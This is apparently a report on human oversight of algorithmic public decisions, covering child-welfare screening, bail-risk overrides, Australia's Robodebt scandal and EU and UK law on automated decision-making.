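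Even with that advantage, the score alone did no better than teams using the score. The teams came out slightly ahead under realistic assumptions, but the difference could be due to chance. The estimate for children's health supports only the claim that automation would probably not have been an improvement. Grimon and Mills go further in their abstract, writing that people and software together "would outperform" automation. The evidence on who faces investigation is stronger. A rule based only on the score would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than teams working without the score did, with no sign that it would have reduced harm more.

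The researchers also considered a rule requiring teams to investigate the highest-scoring children. Among uninvestigated children with a score of 20, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score, but only 0.1 above when they could. Teams that could see the score had apparently already found most of the children such a rule would help.

These workers had full authority, relevant training, colleagues to argue with and information that the software lacked. A reviewer in the invented food-aid programme had almost none of this and spent 36 seconds alone with a score. The trial is therefore no evidence that such a reviewer would help.

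### Bail judges and the people they detained

American bail judges can also override the software's recommendations when they decide whom to release before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) found that 90 per cent of judges in one large city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

The 2023 working paper by Angelova and colleagues covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges. The city's software estimated each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended detaining the 16 per cent at highest risk of a new arrest. Judges overrode 12 per cent of its recommendations to release, 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain, and 18 per cent of its recommendations overall.

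Simply counting who misbehaved after release would be unfair to lenient judges, who may release riskier people on purpose. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the software at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 of every 100 defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. But the judge had detained some of those 80, so nobody could observe what they would have done if released.

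Other judges' decisions helped fill this gap. Within each shift, the court's rota assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. In an invented example, judges who released 80 per cent of defendants below a certain score saw 12 per cent of those they released miss court or get arrested again, and judges who released 90 per cent saw 13 per cent. Extending this line to a release rate of 100 per cent gives an estimate of 14 per cent for following the software, which would release the whole group. If a judge whose overall release rate matches the software's has a misconduct rate of 16 per cent, her overrides have added two percentage points.

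In the real data, judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. An estimated 69 per cent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. That estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be from about 41 to 97 per cent. The finding that 90 per cent did worse than the software is firmer, because it changed little when Angelova and colleagues used a different cutoff, counted only violent offences, or weighted offences by their cost to society.

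By contrast, a study of a single judge found that the software alone did worse than the judge, who went against its recommendations in just over 30 per cent of cases (Harvard Gazette, 2024). Seeing the recommendations made little or no difference to the judge's accuracy. James Greiner, one of the researchers, said the software seemed to have been set too harshly.

The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they measured how well judges and software ranked defendants by risk. A badly chosen cut-off would not lower the software's measured performance. A judge could be worse than the software at ranking people and still have a better sense of how many to release. One judge is also too few to support conclusions about judges in general.

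### What set the better judges apart

In Angelova and colleagues' study, the better judges overrode the software about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The two groups were also similar in experience, sex, race and politics, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

Weaker and better judges differed mainly in how they used information that the software did not have. Weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to specific warnings from court staff, such as that a defendant was a threat to the community. They also became more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while awaiting trial. In a survey, they attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race,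 while the better judges cared more about mental health, drug use and money.

In these comparisons, the better group consists of judges whose estimated probability of doing worse than the software was under 90 per cent, so it may include some who did worse. The definition is loose because, even with about 610 cases per judge on average, the individual estimates were too uncertain to identify the 10 per cent who beat the software. Skill still seems to explain part of the difference, because judges' performance in the first half of their cases helped predict their performance in the second half.

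The judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The Colorado teams discussed each case together, and the software gave them no recommendation to accept or reject. Either difference might help explain why the teams did better, though neither study tested this.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences of certain decisions for judges, perhaps because a judge who follows the software can share the blame for a mistake.

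### Poland's rarely changed profiles

Advisers in Poland's employment service could change the category that software assigned to a job seeker, but they did so much less often than American judges overrode bail recommendations. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, has put the share of categories changed at fewer than 1 in 100. That figure is worth checking against the labour ministry's statistics before relying on it.

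A rate this low limits how many mistakes the advisers can have corrected. If the software put 10 of every 100 people in the wrong category and advisers changed one, at least nine people stayed in the wrong category. If it made only one mistake per 100, advisers could have corrected every mistake at the same rate. To tell these possibilities apart, the employment service would have needed to reassess a random sample of the profiles that advisers left unchanged.

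A low override rate also does not prove that advisers had no influence. Like Australia's aged-care assessors, they may affect a result through the answers they record. More overrides would not necessarily have improved decisions. The bail judges overrode 18 per cent of recommendations, and most of the judges would have done better by overriding none. The pressure on Polish advisers not to make changes is a stronger reason to suspect that their review was nominal.

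### Do oversight rules legitimise bad systems?

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Governments use them to justify algorithms that would otherwise seem too risky. But people often cannot provide the oversight these rules require, because they accept bad advice from the algorithm and reject good advice. The rules then make a flawed system look safe, and frontline workers take the blame for failures that agencies and suppliers caused. Green wants agencies to show evidence that both the algorithm and the proposed oversight work, and to submit it for public approval before they adopt the algorithm.

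The Colorado trial is good evidence that people can use an algorithm well. It is weaker evidence that they can compensate for a bad one, because the score predicted harm reasonably well and nobody gave the teams wrong scores to see whether they would notice.

The bail study supports Green's doubts about human oversight, but not his whole argument. Most judges oversaw the software poorly, but it was more accurate than they were. Their power to override it made the results worse rather than hiding a worse system.

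Green's proposal also fits the trial, since the Colorado county tested the tool and the people using it together. If another county bought the same software and had one worker spend two minutes on each report, it could cite the trial to claim that research supports human oversight of the tool, although nobody had tested that kind of oversight. Green warns about this false reassurance, which the county could avoid by running its own trial.

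### When overrides are limited

Reviewers often cannot correct every mistake they see. In the invented food-aid programme, each reviewer had time for at most 16 overrides a day. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) ask how a caseworker should use a limited number of overrides, with homeless services as their example.

In the model, two households arrive in each period and one housing place is available. The standard rule gives the place to the worse-off household. The caseworker can override the rule and give it to the other household if that household would benefit more. The gain from an override is the difference between the two benefits, or zero if the worse-off household would also benefit more.

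The caseworker has to decide whether to use an override now or save it for a better opportunity. Let V(*t*, *k*) be the total welfare the caseworker can expect with *t* periods and *k* overrides left. With *t* periods left, including the present one, an override is worth using if its gain is at least

V(*t* − 1, *k*) − V(*t* − 1, *k* − 1),

which is the value of having one more override for the remaining periods.

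Suppose a caseworker has one override to use within two weeks and measures gains in extra days of stable housing. In half of all weeks, an override gains nothing. In the other half, it gains between 8 and 12 days in one city, with an average of 10. Saving the override for the second week is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 days on average. Any gain in the first week would be larger than that, so the caseworker uses the override immediately if it would gain anything, which has a 50 per cent chance of happening.

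In another city, nine out of ten useful overrides gain 4 days and the tenth gains 64. The average is again 10 days, so saving the override is still worth 5 days. But the caseworker should pass up a gain of 4 days and wait for a possible 64, so the chance of using the override in the first week is only 5 per cent.

Counting the gains in hours instead of days would multiply both the gains and the value of waiting by 24, so the caseworker would make the same choices. Pokharel and colleagues prove this generally for families of distributions that differ only by shifting and stretching. How often the caseworker overrides depends on the shape of the distribution of gains, not on their size. If a few cases matter far more than the rest, a good caseworker will save overrides for them, but if most gains are similar, it makes sense to use overrides earlier.

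A low override rate can therefore result from reviewers saving overrides for more serious cases, as well as from passivity. A food-aid reviewer with 16 overrides a day should not use them on the first 16 small errors if a destitute family might need one that afternoon.

Pokharel and colleagues examined records from homeless services in St. Louis, where caseworkers assign people to emergency shelter or transitional housing. Caseworkers departed from their usual pattern more often when places had recently opened up, on Mondays, and early in the financial year. The researchers had to infer the usual pattern from the data, and they acknowledge that staffing and intake schedules could explain the timing. The findings also do not show whether these departures left people better off.

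In the model, an override is an improvement whenever it raises total welfare, even though it takes a place from the household in greater need. An agency that puts need first would reject some of those overrides. The model also assumes that caseworkers can tell how much each household would gain. If they misjudge those gains as often as most of the bail judges misjudged risk, giving them more overrides will make the results worse.

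## Robodebt: what senior officials knew and did not stop

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering alleged debts from people who had received welfare payments. Although it did not allocate aid, it is relevant here because a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, obtained the senior officials' legal advice, emails and Cabinet papers. In most of the earlier cases, outsiders can learn something about how reviewers handled individual files but very little about what senior officials knew.

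The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, ran the scheme from 2015 to 2019. The Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy.

### How averaging created a debt

Under Australian law, a person's benefit for a fortnight depended on what they earned in that fortnight. But the tax office's records showed only the total each employer had paid them over a longer period, often a year. When this total did not match the earnings a person had reported, Robodebt's software prompted them to explain the difference online. If they did not, it divided the total evenly among the fortnights and raised a debt for every fortnight in which the average was too high for the benefit paid.

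Suppose, using invented figures, that the full benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar a recipient earns above 100. A warehouse worker earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight from July to December and claims no benefit. She then loses her job and receives the full benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights of the financial year, a total of 6,500 dollars. She has reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

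Her earnings for the year were 26,000 dollars, which averages to 1,000 a fortnight. Someone earning that much would be due only 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = 50 dollars a fortnight. The software therefore calculates that the department overpaid her by 450 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights, or 5,850 dollars in total. The scheme's 10 per cent penalty raises the calculated debt to 6,435 dollars, almost everything she received while out of work.

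Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount all year, but people often claim benefits because they have just lost work. LSJ, a journal for lawyers, explains that a yearly figure cannot establish that somebody was overpaid in a particular fortnight. People could use old payslips to show they had not been overpaid, but the scheme went back about five years, and they might not have kept them.

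### The check that disappeared

Before Robodebt, a mismatch with tax records only started an investigation. A compliance officer examined the file, contacted the person and could require the employer to supply records. The department reviewed about 20,000 files a year this way, according to the inquiry's findings in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Robodebt was to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. Officers would have needed 43 years to review them at the old rate, so the department planned to handle most of them online without an officer.

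The Royal Commission thought the extra cases were also less promising, because earlier reviews had probably found most of the real overpayments. InQld (2023) reports that the government had expected the scheme to save $4.7 billion, but it saved $406 million and cost $971 million.

Some officials believed that they had changed very little. Before Robodebt, compliance officers had sometimes averaged a person's income when they could find no better evidence. In *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation of six people involved in Robodebt, two of the scheme's developers said they saw no difference in principle between the old practice and the new one. The investigators accepted that this belief was honest.

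The department kept the same arithmetic but stopped phoning employers first. An officer who phoned the warehouse worker's employer would have learned that she left in December, and would have had no reason to average her income. Without that call, the department used averaging, which had been a last resort, on anyone who failed to answer a letter. A board that asked only whether the formula had changed would have missed this.

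The remaining staff had limited power to correct the results. A whistleblower said officers were not allowed to check the results against evidence the person or employer had already supplied.

### Legal advice and the pilot

Social Services first received legal advice in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. In February 2015 Human Services sent a brief on the proposal to Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister. According to the Royal Commission, Human Services recognised in the brief that averaging would require a change in the law. Morrison authorised the departments to develop the proposal further.

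On 27 February Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told two Social Services officials that the revised proposal would not involve averaging. He also removed the reference to averaging from the draft Cabinet submission. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that he had intentionally misled the officials. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March, after receiving a submission that promised no change to how the department assessed income.

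Withnell's deception is only part of the explanation. By 25 March the two officials knew that the proposal still involved averaging and had come to accept Human Services' view that it needed no new law. Nobody obtained independent legal advice on that question.

Human Services then ran a pilot. The Royal Commission called the results alarming because they implied that, at full scale, 60 per cent of the planned cases, or about 520,000, would end in debts that were probably inaccurate. The department expanded the scheme anyway. Its decision-makers judged success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, and a wrong debt would raise both figures until someone successfully challenged it.

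### Staff, tribunal members and the Ombudsman

Staff raised problems throughout 2016, but the department left them out of its briefings to the minister. On 10 January 2017 the human services minister, Alan Tudge, learned that a long-serving employee had told a journalist about incorrect debts. Within 15 minutes he dictated a response that did not address the debts. He also asked the department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell, to call him about the allegations. The department publicly dismissed the claims as incorrect, although it had recognised that it needed to add a manual check.

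Several people who had received debt notices died by suicide. The Royal Commission found that their deaths may have led to reviews of individual cases, but that neither department conducted a substantive review of the scheme in response.

Recipients could also challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where some members ruled that averaging income could not prove a debt. The department's legal officers had to advise on whether to appeal. The department accepted these rulings for the people who had complained, without appealing, and went on averaging other people's income. An appeal would have risked a published ruling with consequences for every debt, whereas losing a single case did the department little harm.

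The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating in January 2017, and Human Services paused the scheme to fix practical problems. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, and her colleague Catherine Halbert met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January and did not mention the 2014 legal advice. When the Ombudsman asked for any such advice in February, Social Services sent it together with a new, more favourable opinion. The Royal Commission considered the new opinion wrong and said the lawyer who wrote it had been under pressure.

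Social Services also falsely told the Ombudsman that Human Services had adjusted its process to meet the earlier concerns. Social Services withheld the instructions given to the lawyer in 2014, which would have shown that the advice concerned essentially the same scheme. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law. Human Services resumed it and continued for more than two years, until the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging were unlawful.

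### What the inquiries found about individuals

The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that officials had engaged in "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of legal foundation. In a sealed chapter, it referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reached its own conclusions in March 2026.

| Person | Position | Royal Commission, 2023 | Anti-corruption investigation, 2026 |
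|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell | General manager, Human Services | Did nothing to ensure that Cabinet knew about averaging | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Serena Wilson | Deputy secretary, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Catherine Halbert | Senior official, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino | Chief counsel, Human Services | Withheld unwelcome legal advice and later overstated the case for averaging | No corrupt conduct |
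| Kathryn Campbell | Secretary, Human Services | Took part in misleading Cabinet and kept legal problems from the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison | Social services minister | May have known that the submission misled Cabinet, or dishonestly avoided asking | No corrupt conduct |

Although the four people were cleared of corruption, Deputy Commissioner Kylie Kilgour, who led the 2026 investigation, agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of serious maladministration. Maladministration is not usually corruption under the law she was applying. In 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission, which enforces the officials' code of conduct, found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code 97 times. According to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*, Campbell was responsible for 12 of those breaches,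 which included failing to ensure that anyone sought legal advice and creating a culture that kept problems from being raised.

Kilgour did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions they made to her investigation are inadmissible in criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence was too weak. Both had already retired. Canberra Daily reports that the other investigations called for in the sealed chapter have also ended.

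### Refunds and reforms

The government refunded 746 million dollars to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of 1.751 billion. It settled a class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. Information Age puts that settlement at 1.8 billion dollars, including the refunds and 112 million in compensation. A later settlement provides another 475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of 3,800 dollars each. In September 2026 the government planned to exempt these payments, due before the end of the year, from tax and income tests, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

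The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) makes two recommendations that deal directly with automated decisions. The first is that the government consider a consistent legal framework for them, under which people affected have a clear way to seek review, departments explain in plain language how the process works, and independent experts can examine the rules and algorithms. The second is for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their fairness. Neither would require a person to check a decision before it takes effect, so a department could follow both and still leave the people affected to find mistakes themselves.

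Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, says the government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations in November 2023, some only in principle. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet told Kilgour that by February 2026 the government had implemented the recommendations on responding to the Ombudsman and most of those on budget proposals and government lawyers. Progress on automated decisions looks slower. In March the independent MP Chaney (2026) was still calling for stronger regulation in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, and in October the Ombudsman found that the aged-care department had not met two of the recommendations.

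### Relying on other people's assurances

Morrison's defence is that ministers must be able to rely on their departments' advice, and Kilgour largely accepted this defence. The robodebt submission was one of 51 social services proposals in that year's budget. The Cabinet committee met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks and worked mainly from summaries by the Department of Finance. Senior officials had vouched for the submission. Kilgour also found no evidence that Morrison had told officials to avoid changing the law.

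She thought that if he had asked why the February warning about legislation was gone by March, officials would probably have told him that Social Services now better understood how the scheme complied with the law. He could reasonably have accepted that answer, in her view.

That is a fair answer to the charge of dishonesty, but it is a poor standard for supervising a large automated system. If Morrison had asked for the written legal opinion behind the assurance, officials would have had to produce the unfavourable advice from 2014 or obtain a new opinion. A busy minister cannot recheck 51 proposals, but he can ask for one document when an earlier brief has said that a proposal might need new legislation.

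The defence is weaker for senior officials, because giving reliable assurances was part of their job. Kilgour found that Wilson had accepted Human Services' promise not to use averaging and then failed to check whether it kept that promise. Cabinet relied on the departments, and the Ombudsman relied on what Social Services told him. After April 2017, anyone defending the scheme could cite the Ombudsman's conclusion, although it was based partly on the departments' false account.

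Justice Murphy of the Federal Court, who dealt with the first class action, wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. Investigators will often find it hard to establish years later what officials knew, so directors need to record the warnings and their own responses at the time.

### What directors should have demanded

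Before launch, directors should have required a signed opinion from a lawyer outside the project, stating which law allowed the software to raise a debt when a person did not reply. They should also have read the instructions given to the lawyer, because an opinion on a different scheme would not show that this one was lawful.

Kilgour similarly thought the most effective safeguard would be to attach to the Cabinet submission an independent written opinion that the measure was lawful. She then concluded that the Royal Commission's recommendations were sufficient. But as worded, those recommendations require a statement on whether the law must change and copies of any existing legal advice. They do not require a department to seek advice, so a department that never sought any would have nothing to attach.

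Directors also needed to know the results of challenges and the reasons for each loss. The Royal Commission recommended that both departments bring significant tribunal rulings to senior officials' attention. Directors should also decide how to respond to them. If a tribunal member rules that the method itself is unlawful, the department should either appeal or apply the ruling to everyone in the same position. Human Services did neither and accepted the loss of one debt at a time.

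Staff needed a way to report problems to someone whom the department did not judge by savings or completed reviews. Better feedback to managers, which the Royal Commission recommended, would help with ordinary faults, but the managers who received complaints about Robodebt were under intense pressure to deliver it. Directors should have been able to read serious warnings in the staff's own words, and the person responsible should have had to answer them in writing by a fixed date.

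Directors should have named one person with the authority to stop the system and the duty to explain any decision to keep it running. The pause in January 2017 showed that stopping was possible, but Human Services used it to fix practical problems and resumed without an independent answer to the legal question. The named person should therefore set the conditions for restarting. A pause in debt recovery does little harm, because the government can collect genuine debts later. In a food-aid programme, a pause could leave people hungry, so whoever has the power to stop the software also needs another way to hand out food, such as using the last verified list of recipients.

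## What the law counts as human involvement

Robodebt's software raised debts against people who had not answered a letter, before any official had looked at their cases. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted decisions of that kind since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

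An organisation may still automate such a decision if it has to do so for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorises automation must include suitable safeguards.

Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a signature were enough to avoid it, even a review as short as the 1.2 seconds Cigna's doctors spent per claim would count as human involvement. Regulators rejected that reading early. By 2019 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) was telling organisations that reviewers must weigh up and interpret a recommendation and have the authority to go against it. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) adds that if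 reviewers routinely agree with the software and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated.

### When the score is the decision

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to companies that supply scores, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked SCHUFA for an explanation, it disclosed the score and outlined its method but kept the weights secret. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because lenders were free to use its scores as they liked.

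The court disagreed and held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led lenders to refuse a consumer loan almost every time. The judges also saw a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. The applicant would have no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

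Suppose a contractor calculates the poverty estimates for the invented food-aid agency, whose reviewers have time to override fewer than 3 per cent of them. On the court's reasoning, the contractor could not avoid responsibility by citing the reviewers' role. The ruling concerns contracts, so a court would have to extend it to cover free food. But Article 22 is not limited to contracts, and the family would face the same gap in legal protection.

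The judges set no percentage for "strongly", and a high rate of agreement would not show whether that standard is met. Comparing applicants with similar files and different scores would be more informative. If the lower-scoring applicants nearly always lose, whatever else is in their files, the score probably determines the outcome.

### What a refused person can find out

In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the same court considered what an organisation must explain about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile-phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because the customer failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. The company could explain how different personal data would have changed the outcome, but a complicated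 formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough.

For household B, the family with the donated roof, such an explanation might be that the formula estimated its spending at 34 dollars a person. Without the metal roof, the estimate would have been 20 dollars and the family would have ranked second. The family could then reply that a charity had paid for the roof. If the family were told only that it was "not among the poorest", as in the message Takaful sent in Jordan, it would not know what information to correct.

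A company that claims its method is a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the affected person may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on disclosure in such cases. An EU agency that withheld its weights, as Jordan's aid fund did, would therefore have to let a regulator or court examine them.

This right to an explanation applies to automated decisions under Article 22, so an organisation with real human review may owe the person less information about the software. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills that gap by letting people ask what role a high-risk AI system played in certain decisions, even if a human made the final choice.

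### The AI Act's duties and delays

The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the company that supplies a system and the organisation that uses it. As DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) explains, Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, notice anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 27 requires some users, including public bodies, to describe their oversight and complaints arrangements in an impact assessment before they start using the system.

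Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not generally require a person to approve each result. A supervisor who watches totals on a dashboard and can halt the system might satisfy the Act without opening household B's file, but the decision to refuse B would still be solely automated under the GDPR.

The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Takaful's ranking and Australia's aged-care algorithm would probably be on the list if they were used in the EU and counted as AI. Software that only follows rules written by people does not count as AI under the Act. The Act would therefore probably cover Togo's phone-record model, but might not cover a points formula that staff had drawn up by hand. A proxy means test with weights from a regression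 is harder to classify.

Other allocation systems fall outside the list. It covers risk assessment and pricing in private health insurance but does not mention claims, so a European insurer could argue that a system like Cigna's PxDx is not high-risk. For water and electricity, the list covers safety components, so it would probably exclude both Flint's ranking of homes and software that studies grid connections. The GDPR would offer little help to a wind-farm company waiting for a grid connection, because it protects only people's data.

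The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make many of their existing systems comply. A family refused a benefit before the duties apply would have to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

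### Charities and UN agencies

The GDPR can apply to a European charity's work abroad. If a Danish charity's Copenhagen office chooses cash recipients in Somalia, Article 22 protects those recipients, because the charity handles their data as part of an EU office's work. A charity with no EU office would generally not be covered for the same programme.

The AI Act also applies to organisations based in the EU, but its entry on benefits covers public authorities and those acting for them. That entry could cover a charity that chooses recipients for a government scheme, but probably not one that distributes its own donors' money, even if both used the same software and the families had as much to lose.

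UN agencies are in a different position because the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations gives the UN immunity from "every form of legal process" unless it waives that immunity. The World Food Programme has its headquarters in Rome, but a refugee in Jordan whom its formula excludes could not ordinarily sue it in an Italian or a Jordanian court, and an Italian regulator could not enforce a fine against it.

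The convention also requires the UN to provide other ways of settling private-law disputes, but this requirement may not help claimants. When Haitians sued the UN over the cholera epidemic that began in 2010, an American appeals court upheld its immunity in 2016, even though the UN had given them no other forum for their claims. A dispute over a ration would be even harder to present as a private-law matter.

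The UN's own 2022 principles on the ethical use of AI say that people must be able to override a system, and that decisions affecting individuals' fundamental rights must not be left to AI. No outside regulator enforces these principles. Donors can make funding conditional on error measurements or working appeals, and governments on WFP's Executive Board can ask for the same. A charity does not acquire the UN's immunity simply by signing a contract with WFP, so the law may bind a charity that draws up a list even when it cannot be enforced against WFP for using that list.

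### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

Britain has relaxed its version of Article 22. Most of the data-protection changes in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. The old law prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects except under specific conditions. Organisations may now make these decisions more freely if they provide safeguards, as the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) explains. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

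Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets out what this means for a reviewer. The reviewer should have the training to understand the system and its risks, consider the relevant facts, and have the discretion and authority to change the result before it takes effect. They should do this for every decision, so spot checks are not enough. The organisation should also record how the reviewer was involved.

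Designing the system or entering the data does not, on its own, count as human involvement. By this standard, Australia's aged-care classification is solely automated. A human assessor interviews each applicant, but neither the assessor nor the delegate may change the classification level. Review by Cigna's doctors also fails the standard because they did not look at the facts, although they had the authority to change the outcome.

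The ICO's guidance could create a loophole because it does not treat a system as making its own decision when the system only applies a rule that a human has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. Jordan's aid fund refuses any family with a car less than five years old. A British agency with such a rule might argue that its software made no decision, although the family would be refused just as it would be if a complex model had ranked it too low.

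The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) presents the new guidance, published on 31 March 2026, as a draft and keeps the old version available until a final one replaces it. The consultation closed on 29 May and the ICO expected to finish the guidance that summer, so it is worth checking for a later version before relying on the details. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected before 2027.

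The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers the ICO contacted thought their recruitment software only supported human decisions, but the evidence suggested that the software was often making them. In one case study, software marks candidates green, amber or red. The manager reads the green applications but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though a human clicked the button. By the same reasoning, the food-aid agency would be automating 36,000 refusals if it sent reviewers only the households that the software selected.

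This also casts doubt on surveys in which organisations describe their own oversight. Only 1 per cent of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024. In separate research on firms using AI, 84 per cent said they checked its output and 67 per cent reported significant checking. Some of these firms may have counted a manager glancing at the red applications as checking.

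A UK organisation that cannot review every case properly can instead accept that its decisions are automated. It must then tell people about the decisions, let them comment on and contest them, and provide human intervention on request. This is more honest than nominal review and may be adequate for credit card applications, but in food aid human intervention may come too late, as appeals often do.

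### The Universal Credit trial

IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine-learning model that helps choose which claims its staff should review for Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. The department set up Targeted Case Review in 2022 to find incorrect claims, according to *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, expect the scheme to reach millions of claimants.

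The model is recent. In December 2024 the minister Andrew Western told Parliament that the department did not use algorithmic risk scores to select these cases (Western 2024, in *Universal Credit*). The department did already use automated data matching to refer some of them, according to the Child Poverty Action Group's guide *DWP’s Targeted Case Review*.

DWP says its staff will always make the decisions on the selected cases. That covers whether to change or stop a payment, but a person or a system must first decide whose claim to review. Article 22A has to be applied to these two decisions separately.

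The department has a good case on payments, because an official who reads the claimant's documents and is free to leave the payment alone is meaningfully involved. Selection for review also does not seem to determine the outcome. Research by the Administrative Fairness Lab found that only 21 per cent of reviews identify a payment error. If that rate held with the model, it would be hard to argue that officials were drawing strongly on the selection, as in the SCHUFA case. British courts may consider that ruling but do not have to follow it.

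The selection is harder to judge. The department says the model helps officials prioritise cases. This could mean that an official examines each suggestion and rejects the weak ones, or that the highest-scoring claims go straight into the queue. The second process would have no meaningful human involvement.

Selecting a claimant for review would still fall outside Article 22A unless the selection had a legal or similarly significant effect. DWP could argue that a review does not itself change anyone's payment. But claimants under review have to produce documents or risk losing their benefit, and a review can lead to repayment, a penalty or prosecution. Big Brother Watch complains in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that people receive these demands with minimal explanation. The ICO's draft does not discuss selection for review, but it says that a decision with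 little effect on most people can be significant for those at risk. An organisation that cannot reliably tell who is at risk should give everyone the safeguards. Selection looks significant for a claimant who is too ill to gather months of bank statements.

The department keeps some of the model's criteria confidential so that people cannot evade it. That is a reason to withhold the criteria, but not to withhold how often officials reject the model's suggestions or what information they see when they do.

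An older model, which assesses requests for advances on a first Universal Credit payment, shows why selection matters. DWP says it is about three times better than a control group at identifying high-risk requests (Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*). But the department's own analysis in February 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality (Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*). Over three years, officials rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged (Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). That figure is little help in judging the quality of their review without the number of flagged requests they approved.

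None of this shows that the new model is biased. But if it did select disabled people for review too often, a fair final decision could protect their payments but not undo the stress of the review.

### California, Canada, Washington and Australia

Under the GDPR, UK law and California's rules, real human involvement exempts a decision from the provisions on automation. This gives organisations a reason to exaggerate the reviewer's role. The other rules compared here can also apply when software only assists a person, so organisations do not avoid them by adding a reviewer.

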